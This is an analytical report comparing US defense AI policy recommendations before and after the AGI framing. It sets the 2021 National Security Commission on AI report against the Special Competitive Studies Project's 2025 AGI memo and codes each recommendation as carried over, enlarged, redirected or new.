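# Defense AI Reports Before and After the AGI Framing: What Changed in the Recommendations

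## The two generations of reports and how to compare them

Since 2018, congressional commissions, research institutes and the Pentagon's own scientific advisers have given the US government a great deal of advice on artificial intelligence (AI) and national defense, including what research to fund, which systems to buy, whom to hire and which technologies to keep from China. The reports written between 2018 and 2021 mostly treated AI as software for particular jobs, such as finding targets in drone footage or planning supply routes. They hardly mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A second group of reports, published between 2023 and 2025, put AGI at the center and presented their advice as a response to its arrival. Several came from the same institutions as the earlier reports.

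The later reports still recommend much of what the earlier ones did, including a technology strategy office near the President, more money for research and tighter export controls. Comparing the recommendations one by one is the only way to tell whether the AGI framing changed the advice to government or just gave older agendas a new name.

### Who wrote the reports, and for whom

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wrote the fullest of the earlier reports. Congress created it in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, for fiscal year 2019. According to the *Preface* to its final report, Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who examined subjects including research funding, the workforce, military risk, ethics and "the future evolution of AI". The commission published an initial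 report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and the final report in March 2021.

Several smaller documents belong to the same generation. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) covered intelligence analysis, logistics, cyberspace, command and control, and military vehicles. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the armed services, reviewed the Pentagon's AI effort in 2019. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) preceded the others. JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, and a Pentagon research office sponsored the study.

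*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that, as of July 2024, American policymakers had only recently begun to discuss AGI. In March 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report that the State Department had commissioned. Its three writers had spoken with more than 200 officials, experts and AI company workers, according to a TIME account that OODA Loop reposted, and the report compared the destabilizing potential of advanced AI and AGI with that of the first nuclear weapons. On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which sends Congress recommendations every year, published a list of 32. The top recommendation, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

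Two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) published *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a six-page memo to the President. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the AI Commission, had founded SCSP with members of the Commission's staff to continue the Commission's work. RAND began its own series on AGI in the same year. Two follow-ups appeared in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) came out of a forum at the Capitol. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews methods for predicting AGI and adds recommendations for the United States.

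| Date | Authors | Written for | Mandate or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | JASON | Pentagon research leadership | Questions from the sponsor about AI and AGI |
| April 2018 | Congressional Research Service | Congress | Standing research service |
| 2019 | RAND | The Pentagon | Review of its AI effort |
| March 2021 | NSCAI | President and Congress | Section 1051, fiscal 2019 NDAA |
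| March 2024 | Gladstone AI | State Department | Government commission |
| November 2024 | U.S.-China Commission | Congress | Annual report |
| January 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project | President | Private initiative |
| From 2025 | RAND | US policymakers | Its own research on AGI |
| January 2026 | Federation of American Scientists | US policymakers | Forum at the Capitol |
| April 2026 | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | US policymakers | Review of forecasting methods |

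The AI Commission's report attached detailed blueprints, draft laws and draft executive orders to sixteen chapters. SCSP's memo was six pages long and meant to persuade a new President. SCSP may have left a proposal out of the memo because it no longer supported the idea, or only because there wasn't room.

The reports also define AGI differently. The U.S.-China Commission's definition, as quoted by the Washington Times (2024), requires systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task." SCSP instead borrowed a scale of levels from a 2024 research paper. It expected the "next level of AGI" within the year, with the highest levels still to come. On a scale like that, today's AI already counts as a step toward AGI, and almost any AI policy can be presented as AGI policy. SCSP did this to some extent when it described AI Next,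 a $2 billion research campaign that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had announced in 2018, as work on "crucial stepping stones towards AGI." It also treated AGI as another word for "intelligentization", a Chinese term that the AI Commission had used in 2021 when it described Beijing's plans for swarming drones and other AI weapons.

### What the earlier authors knew about AGI

It would be easy to suppose that nobody in defense policy had heard of AGI before ChatGPT. The Pentagon had in fact asked about it directly. In its statement of work for the 2017 study, the office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering complained that existing robots did well in structured settings and badly in the open, uncertain ones that matter to soldiers. Its remedy was to build a science of general machine intelligence. It put four sets of questions to JASON, and the answers were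 discouraging:

- Had the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire general knowledge happened? "Generally speaking, no": progress was still coming one domain at a time.
- Could machines reason and plan in large, uncertain settings? Self-driving cars could cope with some of them, but "elements of general intelligence" had nothing to do with it.
- Did neuroscience yet show how to build machines that users would trust? No, although JASON saw considerable potential in machines that represent their users' goals and plans.
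- Could anyone verify that such agents would do what people wanted? The methods were immature.

JASON concluded that AGI was "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission." It advised the department to keep its AGI research portfolio "modest" and to give significant support to AI that augments human performance.

JASON based this advice on a technical judgment that AGI was a small field separate from deep learning. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had set off the AI boom, and JASON expected the boom to affect AGI "only modestly". That judgment now looks wrong, since the language models that later brought AGI to policymakers' attention are products of deep learning. But it was a reasoned position in 2017, and JASON cited a consensus report by prominent AI researchers to support it. JASON had also noticed that each success in AI moves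 the line between AI and AGI. Go, for instance, had long seemed to require general intelligence, until a neural network won at it.

Others drew the same boundary with less argument. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a research center that works mainly for the Pentagon, gave the scope of its AI study on a slide as "Narrow AI not General AI".

Outside groups encouraged the AI Commission to go further. In September 2020, three organizations concerned with catastrophic risk and AI safety, GCRI, FLI and CHAI, answered its call for public comments. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), they wrote that the possible advent of AGI "in coming years or decades warrants particular attention". The sentence comes near the end of a passage on intelligence forecasting, and they based no separate recommendation on it. They gave far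 more space to staff for the National Security Council, safety standards in Pentagon purchasing, and talks with rival countries. So even groups that took AGI seriously did not make it their main point in 2020, perhaps because they thought the commissioners would not listen.

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), dated January of that year, briefly addresses AGI in a background-chapter paragraph headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". It says "some researchers" use the term for AI that reaches beyond narrow expertise. It acknowledges that success would have an enormous economic, social and security impact, but describes breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". Even so, it says the United States "should not shy away" from studying and working toward systems with more human-like capabilities. None of the sixteen chapters that follow is about AGI.

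The "decades away" wording comes from the January draft. The final text of March 2021, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, keeps the heading and the opening sentence, which contrasts the "narrow and deep competencies" of existing AI with human abilities. The commissioners had also seen that language models were improving. Both versions of the chapter cite the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and remark that few people five years earlier would have predicted text "almost indistinguishable from human prose."

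By then, people were also comparing AGI development to the atomic bomb project. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) is subtitled "How Could We Tell When AGI is a 'Manhattan Project' Away?" and appeared four years before the U.S.-China Commission asked Congress to fund such a project.

### Four codes for a recommendation

This report compares the two generations by matching each recommendation in a later report with the most similar one in the earlier reports, based on who must act, by what means, and on what object. If all three match, the recommendation is *carried over*. If they match but the later version calls for much more money, speed or authority, it is *enlarged*. If the means are the same but the object has changed, it is *redirected*. A recommendation with no counterpart in the earlier reports is *new*. The AI Commission's final report and SCSP's memo, which share some authors, provide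 an example of each.

Both generations of reports recommend a similar White House strategy office, but they give different reasons for it. In its chapter summaries, NSCAI's *The Final Report* urges "a new White House body" to develop a strategy for technological competitiveness. Four years later, the Special Competitive Studies Project called for a small team of technology strategists who would report to the Vice President's office and work full-time on the technology competitions linked to AGI.

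SCSP went further than the commissioners on research funding, though more in speed and authority than in any sum of money. The commissioners asked for "substantial new investments" in AI research and for a national research infrastructure. SCSP dismissed "mere pilot programs" and asked for several simultaneous crash programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. It wanted a computing cluster for AGI on a military base in the Washington region, under a general officer, and a six-month steering committee with its own resources and a direct line to the President. SCSP called the cost affordable but gave no total.

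Both generations of reports recommend export controls, but for different targets. In their January 2021 draft, the commissioners favored "targeted tools like export controls and investment screening" to protect industries critical to national security, and they warned against cutting the technology ties with China that benefit basic research and American companies. SCSP called for strict controls on "sensitive AGI technologies", including source code, hardware designs and training data. A handful of private AI companies hold much of that material, so the recommendation counts as redirected.

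The last code, "new", applies to SCSP's proposal that the National Security Council draw up an "AGI attack framework", a set of options for the President to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that an adversary has turned against the United States. Nothing in the Commission's chapter-level recommendations resembles it. The justification is older, since SCSP's list of threats that would call for such options, including biological weapons platforms and autonomous cyberattack systems, cites page 43 of the Commission's 2021 report.

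Whether a recommendation counts as new often depends on how broadly it is described. The crash programs are enlarged if described as "federal spending on advanced AI" but new if described as "a government project to acquire AGI", because the commissioners never proposed that the government obtain such a system. The same problem arises with SCSP's request for guidelines and regulations to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Under the heading "keep American technology from foreign thieves", the request goes back to the Commission's chapter on technology protection, but a reader who looks for the words "model weights" will code it as new. Broader descriptions favor the conclusion that nothing changed, so an item whose code changes under a reasonable rewording is weak evidence for or against change.

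The recommendations on diplomacy are hard to compare because SCSP did not say which countries it had in mind. The AI Commission wanted a technology coalition with allies and a high-level dialogue with China, as VentureBeat reported. SCSP wanted "international cooperation on AGI security", which may continue the commission's proposals or redirect them. Some entries in SCSP's memo are hardly recommendations. Under "The Nationalization Issue", SCSP asked only that the government clarify its own role and that of private companies in developing AGI.

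The codes also miss recommendations that were dropped, because they classify only those in the later reports. The commissioners regarded talent as "the most essential requirement" for AI and gave it two chapters, on government experts and on the wider competition for scientists and engineers. SCSP's memo has no recommendation on recruitment, education or immigration. This may be only because the memo is six pages long, but a count of carried-over items would not reveal the omission.

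### Why old advice might return

Political scientists have long known that organizations sometimes start with a solution and then look for a problem it could solve. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) gives the classic account. It studies "organized anarchies", mainly universities, where goals are unclear, members do not fully understand the organization's procedures, and participants come and go. In these organizations, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arise more or less independently. The paper compares a decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at hand, including "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". The outcome therefore depends heavily on which problems and solutions are present at the time.

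Cohen, March and Olsen turned the idea into a computer simulation. In most runs, decisions that solved the problems attached to them were not the most common kind. Often the organization decided before any problem was attached to the choice, or after the problems had moved to another choice.

John Kingdon adapted the model to the federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists develop over years, and politics, including elections and changes of administration. When the streams meet, a policy window opens briefly, and people with a favorite proposal hurry to attach it to the current problem. In Kingdon's example, mass transit advocates offered federal subsidies as an answer to traffic congestion, then to air pollution, and later to the energy shortage.

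AGI plausibly played the same role as the energy shortage. The AI Commission's former staff already had finished proposals, the public was newly excited about AI, and a new President was taking office in January 2025. SCSP called its paper a memo to the President, wrote of an "AGI Presidency", and criticized the outgoing administration for its pilot programs. A policy window can also shape later work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* names the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as "the immediate institutional context" for several of its recommendations.

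Both models fit almost any outcome after the fact. Opportunists attach old proposals to new problems, but so do people with good reason to believe that an old proposal also addresses the new problem. Telling these cases apart requires explanations that could turn out to be wrong.

If the later reports only relabeled their advice, most of it should be carried over from the earlier reports, deleting the word AGI should not change what officials are to do, and an institution that later drops the word should keep giving the same advice. SCSP's call for "rigorous research security practices within AGI labs and universities" easily passes the deletion test. The attack framework does not pass as cleanly, because without AGI it is unclear which systems the President would be attacking, or why he would target them.

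A more generous explanation is that advisers repeat recommendations nobody has carried out yet. NSCAI noted in March 2021 that Congress had already written a number of its recommendations into the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. If this explanation is right, the later reports should omit those recommendations and repeat the ones not yet adopted. Comparing the reports with enacted law would test this, although partly adopted recommendations complicate the comparison because a program that Congress authorized but underfunded may reappear as a larger request.

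Some advice may be sound with or without AGI. Better security at AI companies, for example, is useful whenever AGI arrives, and even if it never does. The Federation of American Scientists argued along these lines in 2026, calling the concept of AGI contested and tracing the risks to stronger reasoning and greater autonomy in AI systems rather than to a single milestone. This explanation is hard to distinguish from relabeling, since the recommendations would stay much the same in either case. The best test is whether authors who had no part in the earlier reports and do not use the label give the same advice. If they do, the advice probably survived on its merits, but habit is the likelier cause if it appears mainly at the institutions that gave it before.

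Finally, the AGI framing may have produced real change. If so, there should be new recommendations that make sense only under premises specific to AGI, such as that the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage or that people could lose control of it. The U.S.-China Commission's program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI fits, since it makes little sense if AGI is out of reach. One report can contain all four kinds of advice, so each recommendation is coded separately.

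### What else changed between the two generations

Much of what changed between the two generations of reports had causes other than the AGI framing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the framing's effect. In October 2022, the Commerce Department imposed broad controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. Both events fall between the two generations, and either could have changed defense advice even if nobody had used the term AGI.

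The technology changed greatly between the two generations of reports, which complicates the comparison. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the best language models a few years earlier "could rarely produce a coherent paragraph of text", while those of January 2025 could write computer programs and hold long open-ended conversations. In 2021, few people outside the AI industry had reason to worry about the theft of model weights. By 2025, weights were the main asset of several very valuable companies, and an author with no opinion about AGI could well have recommended guarding them.

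Rivalry with China distinguishes the two generations less clearly, because it was already present in the earlier reports. Inside Defense wrote that the AI Commission's 2021 report approached most of its findings "through the lens of competition with China", and in its January 2021 draft the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The rivalry intensified in the following years. By January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project could point to reports that a model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it declared American "domination" to be the objective.

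Two comparisons help separate the effect of the AGI label from these other changes. The first follows the same institution over time: the AI Commission and SCSP, RAND in 2019 and 2025, and the U.S.-China Commission before and after 2024. This keeps the mission and some of the people roughly constant, so a difference is less likely to come from a change of author. It doesn't isolate the label from ChatGPT or the chip controls, which affected every institution.

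The other comparison is between reports of the same date, some with the AGI label and some without, so the available AI models, the situation in China and the makeup of Congress were the same for both. For example, SCSP's memo and the *International AI Safety Report*, which uses the term "general-purpose AI", both appeared in January 2025. If a recommendation is new since 2021 but appears in both labeled and unlabeled reports, the label is a poor explanation for it. If it appears only in labeled reports, and the same institution had not made it before, the AGI framing is a plausible explanation.

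The AGI framing is only a candidate explanation for the change in recommendations, because authors choose their own labels. People who expect AGI within a few years are more likely both to use the word and to recommend drastic measures, so the expectation may explain the recommendations better than the framing does. The 2020 comment from GCRI, FLI and CHAI helps separate the two. The three groups thought AGI was possible within years or decades, but their comment gave it one sentence and asked for staff, safety standards and diplomacy.

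## The 2021 AI Commission and its successor's 2025 AGI memo

The AI Commission's final report and SCSP's AGI memo are the closest match between the two generations of reports, because the same people led the Commission and SCSP. Schmidt chaired both, and Ylli Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, became SCSP's president. Differences between the two documents therefore probably reflect what these people had come to think about AI, or about the President they were writing for.

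### How the Commission worked

According to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, the commissioners worked for two years, and some of their civilian and military staff were on loan from agencies the commission was advising. NSCAI reports that commissioners and staff took part in hundreds of discussions with ethicists, entrepreneurs, soldiers and diplomats.

NSCAI issued recommendations every quarter. Its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) contains 66. Some are small by Washington standards, such as a request for $5 million for the Army's AI Task Force to educate senior leaders and start building a technical workforce. Others grew over time. In October 2020 the chairs were already asking for a White House technology council, and by March 2021 the Commission had drafted an executive order for the President to sign.

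Several commissioners came from companies that sell computing to the government. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy was about to take over Amazon, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist and Andrew Moore led Google's cloud AI business. Moore and Horvitz abstained from voting on chapters 2 and 11 of the 756-page report because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported. These chapters cover the Pentagon's digital infrastructure and federal investment in AI research, including cloud computing for researchers. The technology industry also had a large part in the 2021 advice, which is relevant to any suspicion that the AGI framing serves the industry.

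### What the sixteen chapters asked for

The Commission's best-known target was for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* (chapter 3) defines this as service members having basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, so a Pentagon that used the AI of 2021 everywhere would have met it.

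To reach the target, the Commission wanted the Pentagon to set readiness goals and design a joint warfighting network by the end of 2021. It also wanted the Pentagon to buy software faster and give up weapons unsuited to AI-enabled war. It called for the department's spending on AI research to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021).

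NSCAI's *Final Report* set a larger target for non-defense AI research, proposing that spending double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Andrea Peterson reported for the American Institute of Physics that part of the money would go through a new National Technology Foundation. The two targets add up to $40 billion, which Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment" in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They wanted perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories, and expected "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years."

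The doubling schedule called for $16 billion in civilian funding in fiscal year 2025, but the government spent roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of that, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

On people, the Commission was more inventive than on money. In chapter 6, NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, it called the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to the 2025 target and proposed three new institutions:

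- Digital Corps inside the agencies, with their own career rules, modeled on the Army's Medical Corps
- a civilian reserve whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year
- a Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university for future civil servants, modeled on the military academies.

Chapter 10 added fellowships, school reform and easier visas and green cards for skilled immigrants.

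Three chapters of NSCAI's report dealt with the government's own use of AI. Chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, warned that AI systems are often brittle at the edges of their competence and that existing methods of testing military equipment could not provide enough assurance about them. The Commission wanted the Pentagon to test continuously, the National Institute of Standards and Technology to maintain standards and metrics, and every national security department and armed service to appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI. Chapter 8, *Upholding Democratic Values*, recommended public reporting on government AI, stronger oversight and a way for people to seek redress when an AI-assisted decision harms them. Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but urged the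 President to state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

The remaining chapters covered foreign threats, intelligence, patents, chip manufacturing, technology protection, alliances and related technologies from biotechnology to energy storage. The Technology Competitiveness Council proposed in Chapter 9 would coordinate work in all these areas from the White House.

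### SCSP between the two documents

Before turning to AGI, SCSP spent its first years after the Commission's report writing plans for technology policy in general. In an early chapter, *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, SCSP complained that the United States had almost missed the strategic importance of microelectronics, 5G and AI because nobody in government was responsible for spotting such technologies. A longer 2023 report with the same title has a part on an "organizational home" for technology strategy and another on action plans for individual technologies. SCSP followed it with plans for advanced networks and computing in 2023 and one for energy in 2024.

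SCSP added AGI to its program in May 2024 with *Vision for Competitiveness*. In the foreword, Schmidt and Bajraktari presented the paper as a homage to NSC-68, the secret 1950 report that set out American strategy for the Cold War. The paper recommends that the United States mobilize the technology, economies and armed forces of the free world, rather than carry on as before or withdraw from the world.

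AGI is one of roughly thirty headings in that program, alongside fusion power, faster networks, quantum computing and manufacturing. The advice under it is fairly mild, saying that the government should identify and remove obstacles to American progress toward AGI, prepare schools and the labor market for disruption, fund work on misuse and on AI systems that do not do what their makers intend, and coordinate with allies. Elsewhere the paper recommends national "moonshots", public financing to draw private money into manufacturing, and immigration reform for skilled workers.

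The paper came out a month before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. His long essay argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that AI companies were failing to protect their secrets from China, and that the US government would end up running its own AGI project. The essay attracted a great deal of attention, but SCSP had already called for a national effort to win the AGI race, citing the Manhattan Project, the space race and the Covid vaccines as models. SCSP's turn toward AGI therefore didn't depend on the essay, although both may have drawn on the same conversations.

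SCSP's paper also depends on AGI much less than Aschenbrenner's argument, which fails without it. A reader could remove the paper's AGI heading and keep nearly all of its program.

The emphasis had shifted by September 2024, when Bajraktari published "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency is Coming" in *Foreign Policy*. SCSP used the phrase in its January 2025 memo. The web version, *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, identifies the intended readers more precisely than the six-page edition.

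### The memo, item by item

The memo has sixteen recommendations under three headings: organization, money, and offense and defense. The table pairs each recommendation with its closest match in the Commission's chapters.

| SCSP's recommendation, January 2025 | Closest match in the Commission's report, 2021 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel "moonshots" to acquire AGI | Chapter 11: research funding | Enlarged or new, depending on the wording |
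| AGI cluster on a military base near Washington | Chapter 11: national AI research infrastructure | Redirected |
| Six-month steering committee | Chapter 9: outside advisory committee | Enlarged |
| Strategy team under the Vice President | Chapter 9: Technology Competitiveness Council | Carried over, on a smaller scale |
| Funding for the moonshots and for civilian agencies' AI | Chapter 11: $32 billion a year by 2026 | Carried over |
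| Infrastructure investment bank | None | New |
| AGI attack framework | None; the threats are in chapter 1 | New |
| Counter-proliferation playbook | Chapter 4: research on preventing the spread of AI weapons | Redirected |
| International cooperation on security | Chapter 15: technology coalition | Carried over, if it means allies |
| Export controls on code, designs and data | Chapter 14: controls on chipmaking equipment | Redirected |
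| Action against theft of intellectual property | Chapters 12 and 14 | Carried over |
| Research security in labs and universities | Chapter 14: research protection | Carried over |
| Mandatory cybersecurity standards | Chapters 1 and 14: security of government AI and research institutions | Redirected |
| A position on open-source models | None | New |
| Rules for protecting model weights | Chapter 1: theft of AI systems | Redirected |
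| Clarifying the roles of government and companies | Chapter 9: principles only | New, but asks for no particular action |

Ten of the sixteen items are carried over or redirected. The rest of the case depends on what SCSP meant by the other six and how much of each old item it kept.

The memo opens with moonshots, the item that departs furthest from the Commission's language. In 2021 the commissioners wrote that the AI race was "not like the space race to the moon", and Schmidt and Work used "moonshots" for projects such as vaccine discovery, in which the United States should race together with its partners. The Special Competitive Studies Project used the word for national programs to acquire "AGI platforms and applications for national security purposes".

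SCSP also replied to the old objection, arguing that AGI is not "a pure hardware game" like the space race, so the government can afford several moonshots at once. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, which compares American and Chinese electricity generation, counts data centers and proposes a bank to finance infrastructure. If AGI needs all of that, running several programs in parallel would be expensive.

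The two documents also differ on how to spend research money. In its October 2020 recommendations, NSCAI proposed spreading it across long awards that let leading researchers follow their own ideas, shared test sites, and public data sets. Its closest proposal to a moonshot was a prize challenge, run by DARPA, for what the agency calls "third wave" AI. SCSP's memo describes DARPA's earlier third-wave campaign as the most ambitious American effort so far. The Commission's work therefore contained a precedent for a focused government push, but on a much smaller scale and without any plan for the government to own the result.

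The computing cluster is better described as a redirection of the Commission's proposal than as more research funding, which is how it looks when grouped with the moonshots. The Commission had asked for publicly funded computing, test sites and data to "broaden access to AI" across the country. SCSP wanted publicly funded computing at a single site for the government's own use, under the President's "AI Czar" and a general. The model was Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that sped Covid vaccines into production.

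The 2025 memo gives two reasons for choosing a military base: officials would have ready access, and construction would be faster because the armed forces can get permits quickly and have their own engineers. Both reasons would apply equally to a cluster for ordinary AI.

**The steering committee.** SCSP modeled its six-month committee on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists drove the development of radar and the atomic bomb. The Commission had also proposed a body of experts from outside the government. Under its draft executive order, up to 16 of them would serve unpaid for two years, but they could only advise the technology council. SCSP's committee would have its own resources and report directly to the President, so the item counts as enlarged.

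**The strategy team.** SCSP's proposal for the Vice President's office is a good test of whether the AGI memo relabeled earlier recommendations, because the Commission described its own version in detail. NSCAI's chapter 9, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, argued that the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the science office each handled part of technology policy and that nobody could reconcile them. Its draft order would have created a council chaired by the Vice President, with most of the cabinet as members and a new assistant to the President running the staff. The council would have written a national technology strategy every year and worked with the budget office to bring agency budgets into line with it.

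SCSP kept a role for the Vice President, the purpose of the commission's proposal and some of its wording. The commissioners had urged the government to "win the associated technologies competitions", and SCSP wanted its proposed team to work on "the associated technology competitions". Both meant fields such as energy and networks that support AI or depend on it. The memo left out the cabinet members, the yearly strategy and the power over budgets, and asked only for "a small elite team".

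The AGI framing did not make every request bigger. SCSP believed that the next level of AGI would arrive within the year, yet it asked for a weaker coordinating body than the Commission had proposed in 2021 for AI and other emerging technologies. SCSP may have given up on a new council, or it may have thought that a small team would appeal more to an incoming administration. Either way, replacing "AGI" with "AI" would not change the substance of the recommendation, and SCSP had been looking for an "organizational home" for the same work since at least 2023.

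SCSP asked for a way to "completely support" both the moonshots and AI for the civilian agencies, and called its approach to funding "conservative". The Commission had been more open about the cost, with annual targets and a forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars, so there is no evidence that the AGI framing led to a larger funding request. The request for civilian funding is better explained by the government's spending, which was still far below the Commission's targets. SCSP had been publishing papers on federal research budgets throughout 2024.

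The infrastructure bank, which was not among the 2021 recommendations, would offer low-interest loans, loan guarantees and equity investments for large projects, much as the Export-Import Bank does for trade. SCSP had already proposed similar public financing for manufacturing in May 2024, arguing that private investors avoid long-term, high-risk projects. In January 2025 it proposed the same tool for AGI, much as Kingdon's mass transit advocates attached their solution to new problems. The proposal would also make sense, though, if AI companies were struggling to finance power plants and data centers.

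The attack framework is the clearest addition in SCSP's memo. The threats that SCSP listed to justify it, from biological weapons to autonomous propaganda, all have counterparts in the NSCAI report's first chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, which covers AI-enabled biotechnology, faster cyberattacks and tailored disinformation. The Commission's remedies were defensive and included a round-the-clock center against foreign disinformation, AI tools to protect government networks and an updated biodefense strategy. It did want "red teams" to take an offensive posture, but only to break the government's own AI systems and find their flaws.

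SCSP justified the change by analogy with cyberwar. It argued that the United States had organized for cyberwar too late, even though the Reagan administration had foreseen the problem in 1984. That argument would support attack options against any dangerous new class of weapon. The AGI framing adds the idea that the President may need to delay or destroy an AI system itself.

SCSP wanted the officials who try to stop the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons to take on AGI as well, and it wanted export controls on AGI code, designs and data. The Commission had proposed the same kinds of measures for other technologies. It asked for research on ways to keep autonomous weapons from spreading, such as features that lock out unauthorized users, and for export controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

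NSCAI gave a reason for that choice in chapter 4, where it noted that AI algorithms are dual-use, often open-source and "inherently transmissible", and that they are difficult to stop with export controls. SCSP recommended controls on this kind of material without answering the objection. It could have argued that things had changed, because in 2025 a few companies held the most capable models on guarded servers. That argument would apply to those companies' secrets but not to open models, on which the memo says only that the country "needs a simple position". In May 2024 SCSP had been more definite, warning that a company cannot take back an open model if serious dangers emerge later.

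**Research security.** Here the match with the Commission is closest. Where SCSP wrote a single sentence on labs and universities, chapter 14, NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, has a full program for universities:

- a national commission on research protection and a government-sponsored center of expertise
- cybersecurity guidance and incentives for institutions that receive federal grants
- disclosure rules aimed at foreign talent-recruitment programs
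- special review of visa applications from researchers with ties to foreign military and intelligence institutions
- shared information and joint responses with allies.

SCSP added the private "AGI labs" and left out the program. Its memo calls for protecting research but leaves out NSCAI's warning about going too far and doesn't describe what protection might harm. NSCAI had written that stopping Chinese technology theft did not require cutting most research ties, and that 85% to 90% of China's top doctoral students stayed in the United States after graduating.

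The memo's item on corporate theft is even closer to the Commission's advice. The Commission had estimated that Chinese technology theft cost $300 billion to $600 billion a year, and it devoted a chapter to intellectual property. SCSP asked for stronger enforcement and more international cooperation.

SCSP's recommendations on cybersecurity and model weights move an old concern from the government to private companies. In 2021 the Commission had already listed "stealing" among the attacks on AI systems, along with poisoning their data and tricking them into errors. It proposed a framework that government agencies would apply to their own AI. SCSP wanted mandatory standards for AGI developers and "clear guidelines and regulations" for language models and their weights, which in practice means regulating companies such as OpenAI and Google. That is a considerable change for the companies, but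 the growth in the value of their models explains it at least as well as the AGI framing does.

In 2021, the Commission wanted the government to have a stronger hand in technology strategy, but wrote that it was "not calling for a state-directed economy", a five-year plan or anything like China's fusion of military and civilian industry. The 2025 memo from its successor, SCSP, had a heading on nationalization, but treated the question as open and asked only for clarity. The heading may matter more than the request, since nobody would have needed to discuss nationalizing the AI industry if the technology were only software for particular jobs. A few months later, Schmidt co-wrote a paper opposing a Manhattan Project for AGI.

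The four items coded as new are very unequal. SCSP had already proposed something like the bank for other purposes, and the items on open models and nationalization call for the government to decide on a position. Only the attack framework combines a new action with a reason specific to AGI. The moonshots also qualify if "acquiring AGI" means that the government should own an AGI system. A simple count understates the change, however, because the moonshots are the centerpiece of the memo and research security is one line among many.

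Like the table, SCSP's footnotes show no sign that it started over when it adopted the term AGI. The four footnotes in the recommendations cite the 1940 committee, SCSP's own papers on research funding, the Reagan directive on computer security and the Commission's 2021 report. A note just before the recommendations cites SCSP's plans for energy, computing, networks and generative AI. The paper on levels of AGI and an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appear only in the background section, where they support the claim that AGI is near. SCSP therefore used AGI research to explain why the President should act and its own earlier work to decide what he should do. Footnotes are weak evidence of how anyone reached a conclusion, though, and an organization that has studied a subject for years will naturally cite itself.

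### What disappeared

The memo has no counterpart to the Commission's chapters on civil liberties, testing AI systems and autonomous weapons. It also has no counterpart to the chapters on intelligence and on adopting AI across the armed forces, which were the main focus of the 2021 report. SCSP did not mention the "AI-ready" deadline, which fell in the same year as the memo. The memo also omits the two proposed dialogues with China, one on science and technology and the other on avoiding accidental escalation.

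The report is 756 pages long and the memo is six, so not every gap between them is significant. SCSP could also cover other subjects elsewhere in the memo's series, *Memos to the President*.

A fairer comparison is with the Commission's own short texts. The executive summary of the NSCAI report runs to eight pages, including a conclusion, and has a paragraph or more on each of the sixteen chapters. The letter by Schmidt and Work is no longer than SCSP's memo. It also had to leave out most of the report, so the four subjects it kept show what the two men thought most important: White House leadership, talent, chips and research money.

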